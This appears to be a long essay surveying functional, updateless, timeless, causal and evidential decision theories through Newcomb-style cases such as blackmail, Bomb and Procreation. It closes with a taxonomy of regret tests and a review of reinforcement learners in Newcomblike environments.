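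A commenter on the post objected that a simulated agent who knows about Newcomb's Revenge is no longer much use for predicting what she would do in the ordinary problem. The reply was an example with unequal stakes. In "Mini Newcomb" the boxes hold $1 and $1,000. In "Bloody Revenge" they hold $1 million and $1 billion, and the billion goes to agents who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. An FDT agent who may be in either problem takes both boxes in Mini Newcomb, because the billion matters far more than the $1,000. So FDT gives no verdict on a problem until we specify which other problems are possible and how likely each one is. This is a good defence of FDT against the charge of losing, but it still makes FDT's verdicts depend on absent predictors, as in the case of Ann and Bob.

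### The demon and the threat-ignorer

In one of Chappell's own two cases, a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum. It would be better to fall below the minimum, but this hardly makes any particular foolish act reasonable.

A commenter on Chappell's post replied that the demon doesn't respond to any act. TDT and UDT are meant for worlds where outcomes depend on what an agent would do but not on why, and the demon's victim would suffer whatever they chose. This is a fair answer to the demon case. It also answers some similar cases in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, where roving gangs beat up followers of FDT and a demon pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. Yudkowsky already accepts that a predictor could reward people for their genes.

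But the commenter goes too far in saying that all such examples make the same mistake, because Chappell's other case, adapted from Parfit, does depend on an act. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and later takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats at any cost. Tom then leaves him alone until a mental glitch makes him threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and they both die. Chappell thinks that Joe was right to acquire the disposition but disastrously foolish to act on it.

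What a UDT agent would do in Joe's place depends on how often Tom slips. Suppose Joe values avoiding the trouble of shining the shoes at $10 and his life at $1,000,000. If Tom threatens a compliant neighbour every day, being disposed to ignore him is better only if he slips less than once in 100,000 days. If he slips more often, the UDT agent shines the shoes, and Chappell has no objection. If Tom is more reliable, the UDT agent ignores the threat with the bomb in plain view, and Chappell's objection applies in full.

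Another commenter argued that Joe doesn't need to be irrational, only to have Tom believe that he will ignore threats. Given that belief, Tom makes no threats, and each man's strategy is the best response to the other's, which is a Nash equilibrium. This explains why Joe's disposition does him no harm as long as Tom behaves as expected, but not why Joe should ignore a threat that Tom has actually made. Joe's strategy fails a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be the best one from every point the game could reach, however unlikely.

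### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz makes the same objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a case in which a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the agent. Under FDT, the agent should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if she were someone who refuses. Schwarz calls this advice insane because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

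Schwarz's example depends on his stipulation that the blackmailer is extremely reliable. If paying costs $1, ruin costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay, refusing is the better policy only if he targets fewer than one refuser in a million. An FDT agent would pay an ordinary blackmailer who misjudges one refuser in a hundred.

Schwarz does think it reasonable to ask what kind of agent an engineer should build. But the engineer has other ways to get the same behaviour. She could build a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride, who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit to him. She could also build one who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as her own, and so cooperates with the twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. If he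 is right, the success of people who resist blackmail or keep agreements may show only that caring about certain things is beneficial, and it gives us no reason to change our theory of choice.

His *Procreation* case is meant to show FDT agents doing worse than CDT agents. Someone is deciding whether to have children. She is sure that having them would make her miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not have had her. FDT therefore recommends that she have them, and she is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives a much better life.

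The case also separates FDT from Gauthier's argument about beneficial dispositions. The daughter's own disposition had no effect on her father. FDT considers what would have happened if it had given different advice to everyone in her position, including people who died before she decided. Gauthier's argument gives her no reason to care about that, because it concerns only what an agent gains from her own disposition.

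Heighn, who defends FDT on LessWrong, replies that the problem is unfair to FDT because it has the father follow that theory in particular. We can test this reply by having the father follow the same theory as his daughter, whatever it is. Suppose she values a childless life at 100, a life with children at 40, and never existing at 0. Suppose also that a father whose theory advises against having children has a daughter by accident 10% of the time.

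| | FDT daughter | CDT daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Father followed FDT | 40 | 100 |
| Father followed the daughter's theory | 40 | 10 |

With the change, FDT does better, because the CDT daughter usually doesn't exist. Heighn is therefore right that Procreation doesn't show FDT agents doing worse in general. But a CDT daughter who exists because of the accident still has a life worth 100. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point about a case where an agent exists only if her creator expects her to sacrifice her leg. If she is lucky enough to exist anyway, she does better by following CDT and keeping her leg. The daughter in Procreation already exists too, so Schwarz can still ask what she gains by making herself miserable.

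### Whose riches count?

These disputes are partly about how to measure success. As Schwarz says, a CDT agent does better than an FDT agent once both face a blackmailer, but the FDT agent does better if we also count how rarely she meets one. Bentham's Bulldog adds that defenders of each theory can claim it wins by its own measure. CDT agents get the most from what their acts cause, and FDT agents get the most from what their algorithm's output determines. It is circular to argue that FDT wins because it does best by FDT's measure.

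His example for EDT is less convincing. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both smoking and bad health. He says EDT agents will be healthier on average because fewer of them smoke. But if they avoid smoking because of their decision theory, they may have the lesion as often as everyone else.

Greene accepts success as the test, but he means success across many kinds of problems. He defends "success-first" theories mainly by treating decision theory as an experimental subject. We compare how the followers of different theories fare across these problems, and we don't let prior intuitions about rationality overrule the results. An agent who pays every driver would fail this test as soon as she met an inverted driver. But the test can't settle what to do about Ann and Bob until we decide how often each driver should appear in the experiment.

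In *Riches and Rationality*, J. Dmitri Gallow instead separates rational choice from the wealth an agent ends up with by distinguishing having wealth from creating it. A one-boxer usually leaves with more money, but most of it was there before she chose. Given what is already in the boxes, two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing adds nothing. Gallow's causal decision theorist therefore concludes that long-run wealth creation, rather than long-run wealth, is the sign of a rational agent.

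On Gallow's measure, which counts only what an act causes, an inverted predictor makes no difference to what the traveller should do. Once she is in town, paying leaves her $1,000 poorer whichever driver brought her, so refusing is always right. This verdict is more stable than any the argument from success can offer. An FDT agent will object that the traveller's decision also brought about her rescue, which is worth far more than $1,000. Because Gallow's measure leaves out the rescue, it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think about choice causally.

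### Bentham's Bulldog and a reply

One of Bentham's Bulldog's two main complaints about FDT is that it gives no definite advice. He thinks that unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, there is no fact about what it would have predicted if her computation had produced a different output. Defenders could use statistical correlation instead, but this would turn FDT into an updateless form of EDT. It would then take one box even if the predictor only checked for a gene that two-boxers tend to have, a case where FDT is supposed to take both. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) likewise argues that the theory needs facts about what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return, and that there are none.

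If they are right, we don't know what FDT agents would do, so we can't even say that FDT agents win. The argument from success would then have to rely on particular policies, such as paying Ann, and not on FDT as a whole.

His other complaint is that the advice FDT is supposed to give is terrible, and his example is MacAskill's *Bomb* case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, who makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying so. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

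FDT recommends Left. An agent disposed to take Left saves $100 except in one case in 10²⁴, where the predictor errs, so the policy is better unless her life is worth more than $10²⁶. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, proponents sometimes say the agent is also choosing for a huge number of other versions of herself who won't face a bomb, though we have no reason to believe these versions exist.

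In another of his examples, a predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. Under FDT, the people who wake up should cut off a leg. A predictor like this could make almost any act "rational" by rewarding the disposition to perform it.

One defender of FDT answered the essay by proposing a more modest theory. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her decision process, using ordinary methods for checking whether two programs do the same thing. If she finds a likely match, she works out which policy would be best if the other process followed it too, allowing for the chance that the match is false. She adopts that policy only if it beats the CDT act. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her, but two if it only looks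 at her genes, because her genes don't depend on her decision.

This approach avoids any general theory of impossible worlds and gives a definite answer in the standard cases. It doesn't protect the agent from inverted predictors. The defender concedes that the agent would fail against an Omega that rewarded her for choosing her second-best policy.

### Do predictors with aims answer the inverted cases?

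The same reply treats predictors as players in a game. On this view, Bomb resembles a case in which a hacker can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay takes effort and gains him nothing, so he attacks only companies that he predicts will pay. A company that always refuses will almost never be attacked. If he misjudges one and it loses its data, it has lost one round, but refusing was still the better strategy for the game. The defender thinks that critics are judging the unlucky round while supporters are judging the strategy, and that the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle which one to judge.

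In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent made the related suggestion that FDT may be a way of describing games that contain good predictors, and that standard methods give the right answer once a game is described that way.

Ordinary predictors are less arbitrary when they have aims, as the hacker wants his $100 and Ann wants her fare, but inverted predictors can have aims too. Suppose a second hacker bets against the shares of the companies he attacks. He makes money only if a company loses its data, so he attacks only companies that would *refuse* to pay. He uses the first hacker's software, which sends the same demand and automatically restores the data if the company pays, so victims can't tell which hacker attacked them.

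Suppose the data is worth $100,000 and the company will meet exactly one of the hackers, both of whom predict perfectly. If the first hacker comes with probability q, a policy of paying costs $100 × q on average, and a policy of refusing costs $100,000 × (1 − q). Refusing is better only if the second hacker is less than a thousandth as likely to come as the first. A rare inverted predictor with an ordinary financial motive can therefore reverse the advice to refuse.

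The game-theoretic reply helps explain why a good strategy can have a terrible result in some rounds. It doesn't show which predictors the agent should expect, or that she should stick to the strategy after she has lost.

### Acting on a disposition that has paid

One position between judging only the act and judging only the disposition is that acting on a disposition is rational only if it still leaves the agent better off than she would have been without the disposition. Gauthier moved towards a rule like this in the 1990s, arguing that it can be rational to keep a promise that has already brought a benefit but not to carry out a threat that has failed.

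| Case, at the moment of choice | If she acts on the disposition | If she had never had it | Act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller in town with an ordinary driver | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Probably dead | Yes |
| Sleeper who has woken | Awake, without a leg | Probably still asleep | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | $100 poorer | No loss | No |
| Bomb, with the bomb in Left | Dead | $100 poorer | No |
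| Joe, after Tom's glitch | Dead | Alive, shining shoes | No |

The rule keeps the verdict in Parfit's Hitchhiker that made timeless and updateless theories attractive, and it doesn't recommend burning to death to save $100. It also requires a traveller who got a ride from Ann to pay, however likely Bob was to come, because the traveller is alive as a result of her disposition to pay.

The rule won't completely satisfy either side. If Joe follows it, he can't have the disposition that kept Tom away, because Tom can see that Joe would give in to a threat. A UDT agent will therefore say that the rule gives up much of the benefit of having dispositions. Bentham's Bulldog will point out that it still requires the sleeper to cut off her leg, although she is awake and would stay awake if she didn't.

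## Do these cases show regret?

These cases show several kinds of regret, not all of which count against a decision theory. A UDT agent often knows that another act would have left her better off, and followers of other theories sometimes earn more than she does. But if she evaluates policies correctly, she never follows a policy that is worse, by her own prior, than another available to her. A TDT agent sometimes does, because she updates on what she has seen, and she would rewrite herself to avoid this if she could. A CDT agent sometimes does too, and she can lose money she could have kept by walking away.

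### Four tests

The word "regret" covers four complaints that are easy to confuse. Each has its own test.

| Kind of regret | Test |
|---|---|
| Hindsight regret | Hold fixed everything that happened before she chose. Would another act open to her have left her better off? |
| Commitment regret | Go back to before any coin fell or any predictor acted. Would she, by her own theory, pay to bind herself to an act other than the one she will choose? |
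| Envy | By the same prior, does a follower of another theory expect more from the same problem? |
| Shortfall | By her own prior, is some policy that her decision procedure could output worth more than the one she follows? |

The commitment test needs two qualifications. First, Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that an agent may want to bind herself for reasons unrelated to her decision theory. For example, she may expect to forget how a coin landed before she can bet on it, or to start drinking if she goes to a bar. The test therefore applies only to agents who will update correctly, keep the same values and follow their theory. Second, if Omega simulates the agent, the simulated agent must get the same chance to bind herself, because otherwise the two face different problems.

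The next table gives the test results for the earlier cases, assuming perfect predictors. Each entry lists every kind of regret the agent has in at least one possible outcome of the case. In the simulated-TDT problem, the UDT agent faces a version in which Omega simulates UDT. In DP(XDT), each agent faces the problem built against her own theory.

| Case | CDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hitchhiker | Commitment, envy, shortfall | Hindsight | Hindsight |
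| Bob rewards refusing Ann, who comes one time in ten | None | All four | None |
| Counterfactual mugging | Commitment, envy, shortfall | Commitment, envy, shortfall | Hindsight |
| Counterfactual mugging with an equally likely Nomega | None | None | None |
| Simulated-TDT problem | None | Hindsight, envy | Hindsight, envy |
| DP(XDT) | Hindsight, envy | Hindsight, envy | Hindsight, envy |

In the ordinary hitchhiker's case, the TDT and UDT travellers survive but have hindsight regret, because once in town they could have kept $1,000. The CDT traveller dies in the desert with no such regret, because nothing she could have done there would have persuaded the driver to take her. Hindsight regret is therefore a poor guide to how well a theory's followers fare.

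The UDT traveller has no regret in the case of Ann and Bob, even though Ann leaves her to die one time in ten. The traveller may wish she had been disposed to pay, but nothing she does after Ann has read her face could save her. The CDT traveller does as well only because the odds favour refusing. If Ann came nine times in ten, the CDT traveller would have commitment regret, envy and a shortfall, while the TDT and UDT travellers would have only the hindsight regret of paying.

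After tails in counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent has $100 more than a UDT agent. The table still lists no envy for the UDT agent because the test compares the two agents' expected payoffs before the toss. When Nomega is as likely as Omega, all three agents refuse to pay and expect $5,000, so none has anything to regret.

The simulated-TDT problem produces envy without commitment regret. Suppose, before Omega runs its simulation, someone offers to bind the TDT agent to taking both boxes. If the simulated agent gets the same offer, the two make the same choice. Accepting would leave box B empty, so the real agent declines. If she knows that the simulated agent doesn't get the offer, she can tell that she isn't the simulated agent and can take both boxes without binding herself.

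The same reasoning applies to TDT and UDT agents in Skalse's problem. The CDT entry for that problem assumes that CDT settles on the transparent box, as a learning agent can after many rounds. A CDT agent who reasons through the problem keeps changing her mind about which box to take, so whether she would like to bind herself also has no stable answer.

### Why a UDT agent has no shortfall

A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under her prior among those her procedure could output, so her shortfall relative to the others is zero. This is true almost by definition, and it is useful only if she considers every policy open to her and knows how each prediction would change with her policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation she might face.

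A policy can have the best average and still lose in some worlds. To see when this happens, write EU(π) for the expected value of policy π and P(o) for the prior probability that the agent observes some fact o, and separate the worlds in which she observes o from the rest:

EU(π) = P(o) · EU(π | o) + P(not o) · EU(π | not o).

If what she does on observing o affects only the first term, the best policy assigns her the best act in those worlds, so she sacrifices nothing. If somebody in the other worlds responds to what she *would* do on observing o, her act affects both terms. She should then accept a loss L on observing o in return for a gain G elsewhere whenever P(not o) · G is greater than P(o) · L. In counterfactual mugging, the gain adds $5,000 to the average and the loss subtracts $50.

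*Embedded Agency* gives an equivalent card game that needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on a low card, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half, and she always loses 25 cents.

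A UDT agent therefore keeps her card hidden. When she holds a low card, she knows she could save 25 cents by showing it, so she has hindsight regret. She could avoid this regret only by accepting a worse average result.

### Why a TDT agent would rewrite herself

A TDT agent shows her low cards. The card doesn't depend on her computation, so once she has seen it, she stops considering what Bob would have guessed if it had been high. Before the deal, she agrees with the UDT agent that hiding every card is the better policy, and she would pay up to 25 cents a game to make sure she followed it. Before meeting Omega, she would pay up to $4,950 to become someone who hands over the $100. Before learning which driver was coming, she would pay up to $800,100 to become someone who refuses Ann. Updating causes the shortfall in each case by making her stop counting worlds that her choice still affects.

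Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on TDT calls a decision algorithm *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. Such an agent would rewrite her own code if she could, and would otherwise feel "wistful regret". CDT is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent who anticipates the problem expects $1,000 if she stays as she is and $1,000,000 if she rewrites herself to take one box.

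Yudkowsky's example for EDT, "Newcomb's Soda", is a converse of Newcomb's problem. A research subject drinks one of two sodas at random without knowing which. One gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns her $1,000,000 after the study, while the other makes her want vanilla and earns her nothing. She then chooses an ice cream, and she gets $1,000 if she eats vanilla. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

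| EDT agent's estimate | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| When she chooses the ice cream | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| If she binds herself before drinking | $500,000 | $501,000 |

In Newcomb's Soda, an EDT agent would pay up to $1,000 beforehand to stop herself from choosing chocolate ice cream. A TDT agent doesn't need to, because she chooses vanilla anyway, knowing that her decision has no bearing on which soda she drank. Yudkowsky argues that CDT and EDT agents who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. Counterfactual mugging and the card game are outside that class, and there a TDT agent would choose to imitate a UDT agent.

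Yudkowsky doesn't treat every reflective inconsistency as irrational, since a superintelligence could threaten any agent into changing her algorithm. Consistency isn't always a merit either, because an agent too proud of her way of thinking to change it for any sum would be consistent only in a trivial sense. He also knew of no formal method for comparing whole algorithms, so the test works only on particular problems where we can calculate what each algorithm would earn.

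A TDT agent who rewrites herself chooses the new algorithm using the probabilities she has at that moment, so she doesn't become the same as an agent who was updateless from the start. If she already knows that Omega's coin landed tails, she has no reason to become someone who pays.

A CDT agent can also have a shortfall without commitment regret. Meacham considers a Newcomb predictor who made the prediction before the agent was born. The agent can't cause the predictor to fill the opaque box by binding herself to take only that box, so under CDT she never wants to bind herself. She has no commitment regret, but her policy of taking both boxes is still worth far less than taking one.

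### Is the fault in the theory or in the inability to commit?

Commitment regret doesn't require a predictor. In a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster. The pieces are worth 1 in total, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Accepting each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends at −9.

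Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's theory is fine and that her trouble is that she can't bind herself. Meacham rejects this defence. A problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and advice that would have been good there is no help to someone who can't. He proposes a "committal" theory that tells her to act as she would have bound herself to act. It chooses the complete strategy S with the highest value of

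Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where ic is her initial credence that world w would result from S, and iu(w) is the value she initially gives that world. This is very close to UDT, and it doesn't require her to have made any commitment.

One objection is that an agent should be guided by what she believes now. Meacham replies that this objection begs the question if it assumes that reasonable acts are the ones standard decision theory recommends. He thinks only a theory's verdicts in particular cases can support it, and he admits that some of his own theory's verdicts are odd. For example, on its evidential version, an agent should leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

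### Choosing what one will regret

Arntzenius also holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) argues that she sometimes can. His main example is Andy Egan's "Murder Lesion", a case meant to refute CDT. You can shoot at a despot named Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 because he becomes harsher, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot and all of them hit.

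With a 20% chance that you have the lesion, shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2,

so CDT seems to recommend it. Many people find this absurd, because two in three of those who shoot have the lesion. Joyce answers that a CDT agent must use all the free evidence about what her acts would cause before she chooses, just as a blackjack player should look at her own face-down card before asking for another. Finding that you are inclined to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion. As the probability of the lesion rises above 25%, shooting looks worse than refraining and your inclination weakens. Your deliberation settles at exactly 25%, where shooting is worth nothing on average, the same as refraining. Joyce concludes that you may do either.

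In Murder Lesion, you will regret whichever you choose, because deciding to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion and will miss, while deciding to refrain is evidence that you would have hit. Joyce thinks that foreseen regret should count against an act only if it lowers your present estimate of the act's consequences. If an expert warns that you will regret biting into an extremely hot chilli, the warning immediately lowers your estimate of eating it. In Murder Lesion, your estimates already include the possible regrets. Before you choose, there is a 25% chance that the facts would justify regret at shooting and a 75% chance that they would justify regret at refraining. But the loss is 30 from a mistaken shot and only 10 from a missed opportunity, so the expected loss from a mistake is 7.5 either way.

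A defender of UDT can cite Joyce's conclusion that foreseen regret doesn't prove irrationality, but his reasons for it support UDT less. The agent in Murder Lesion can't get the evidence behind her regret until she has chosen, whereas a UDT agent who pays Omega already knows that the coin landed tails. Joyce's rule is to maximise expected causal benefit on all the available evidence, so it tells the UDT agent to keep her $100. The defender still needs a separate argument that the prior should guide the agent's choice.

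### Losing money one could have kept

Regret compares what an agent got with something she didn't get. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that CDT leads an agent to lose money voluntarily, by paying another party when she could have walked away with all her money. In the case described earlier, the seller of the two $1 boxes predicts the buyer correctly 75% of the time. When he chooses, a CDT buyer expects to gain at least 50 cents, but he loses 25 cents on average, whereas refusing would cost him nothing.

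As soon as he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that his box has a one-in-four chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents. He could foresee this regret, and Joyce's defence doesn't excuse the purchase. That defence works in Murder Lesion because neither act is better once the agent has used all her evidence. Here, however long the buyer deliberates, he must think that at least one box has an even chance of being full, so he buys, and the seller profits.

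The seller can still profit on average if she is right 51% of the time instead of 75%, by reducing the prize to $2.02. The buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, while she expects to pay out about 99 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people are often this predictable. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. A buyer could avoid the expected loss by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, but under CDT he never has a positive reason to toss one, and she could empty both boxes if she saw him do it.

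The loss becomes certain when the buyer pays the seller 20 cents the day before to cancel the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't criticize every agent who changes her mind over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent stops wanting to commit to one box once the predictor has examined her, because she can no longer affect the prediction. In the transparent version, an EDT agent changes her mind when she sees into the boxes. The CDT buyer has no such reason to change his mind, because nothing relevant happens between the offer to cancel and the sale.

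By this standard, TDT's inconsistency in counterfactual mugging is less serious, because the TDT agent changes her mind only after learning how the coin landed. UDT's recommendation also needs explaining, since after tails a UDT agent gives up $100 she could have kept. But her policy gains $4,950 on average, whereas the CDT buyer loses 20 cents whatever the boxes contain.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider "policy-CDT", under which an agent chooses a whole policy by its causal effects and then keeps to it. She doesn't pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing is a better policy than paying to cancel. But when the sale is the only decision, she still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average, because she treats the contents as settled. To avoid that loss, she must also recognise that the seller's prediction depends on her policy.

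### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

An agent might learn from experience how to deal with predictors, without following any of these theories. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this using Newcomblike decision processes. In the standard model of learning from rewards, the agent's act and the current state determine the chances of each reward and next state. In a Newcomblike decision process, those chances also depend on the agent's policy, including how often she would choose each act. The paper's practical example is a self-driving car, which other drivers may cut in front of more often if they know it is always cautious.

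They study learners that estimate the value of each act in each state and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the learner still takes is the best act *given that it follows that policy*.

Their version of Newcomb's problem shows how costly this can be. Let x be the probability that the learner takes one box. One-boxing earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10x, so two-boxing looks better by 5 at every value of x. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

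x · 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x,

which is highest when the learner always takes one box. That policy earns 10, but the only policy the learner can settle on is always taking both boxes, which earns 5. It then has no hindsight regret, because one-boxing would have earned nothing given what the predictor had done, yet it has a shortfall of 5. The hitchhiker who pays has the reverse, with hindsight regret but no shortfall.

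The result depends on the learner continuing to try both acts. If it stops experimenting, it may keep taking one box, because it no longer has accurate information about the alternative.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In "Death in Damascus", a traveller must choose between two cities and dies if Death, who like the Omega with ten boxes acts against whatever he foresees, has predicted her choice. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't do this, so it keeps switching. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when the rewards and the chances of each next state vary continuously with the policy. But they construct a problem with three acts in which even learners that randomise more smoothly almost surely never settle on a policy.

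Their simulations gave better results for an uneven version of Death in Damascus, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. Learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found that policy.

These are early results about one family of learners. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could in principle avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies, but leave open whether this would be practical. The 2026 work on infra-Bayesian learners studies the question for a different kind of learner.
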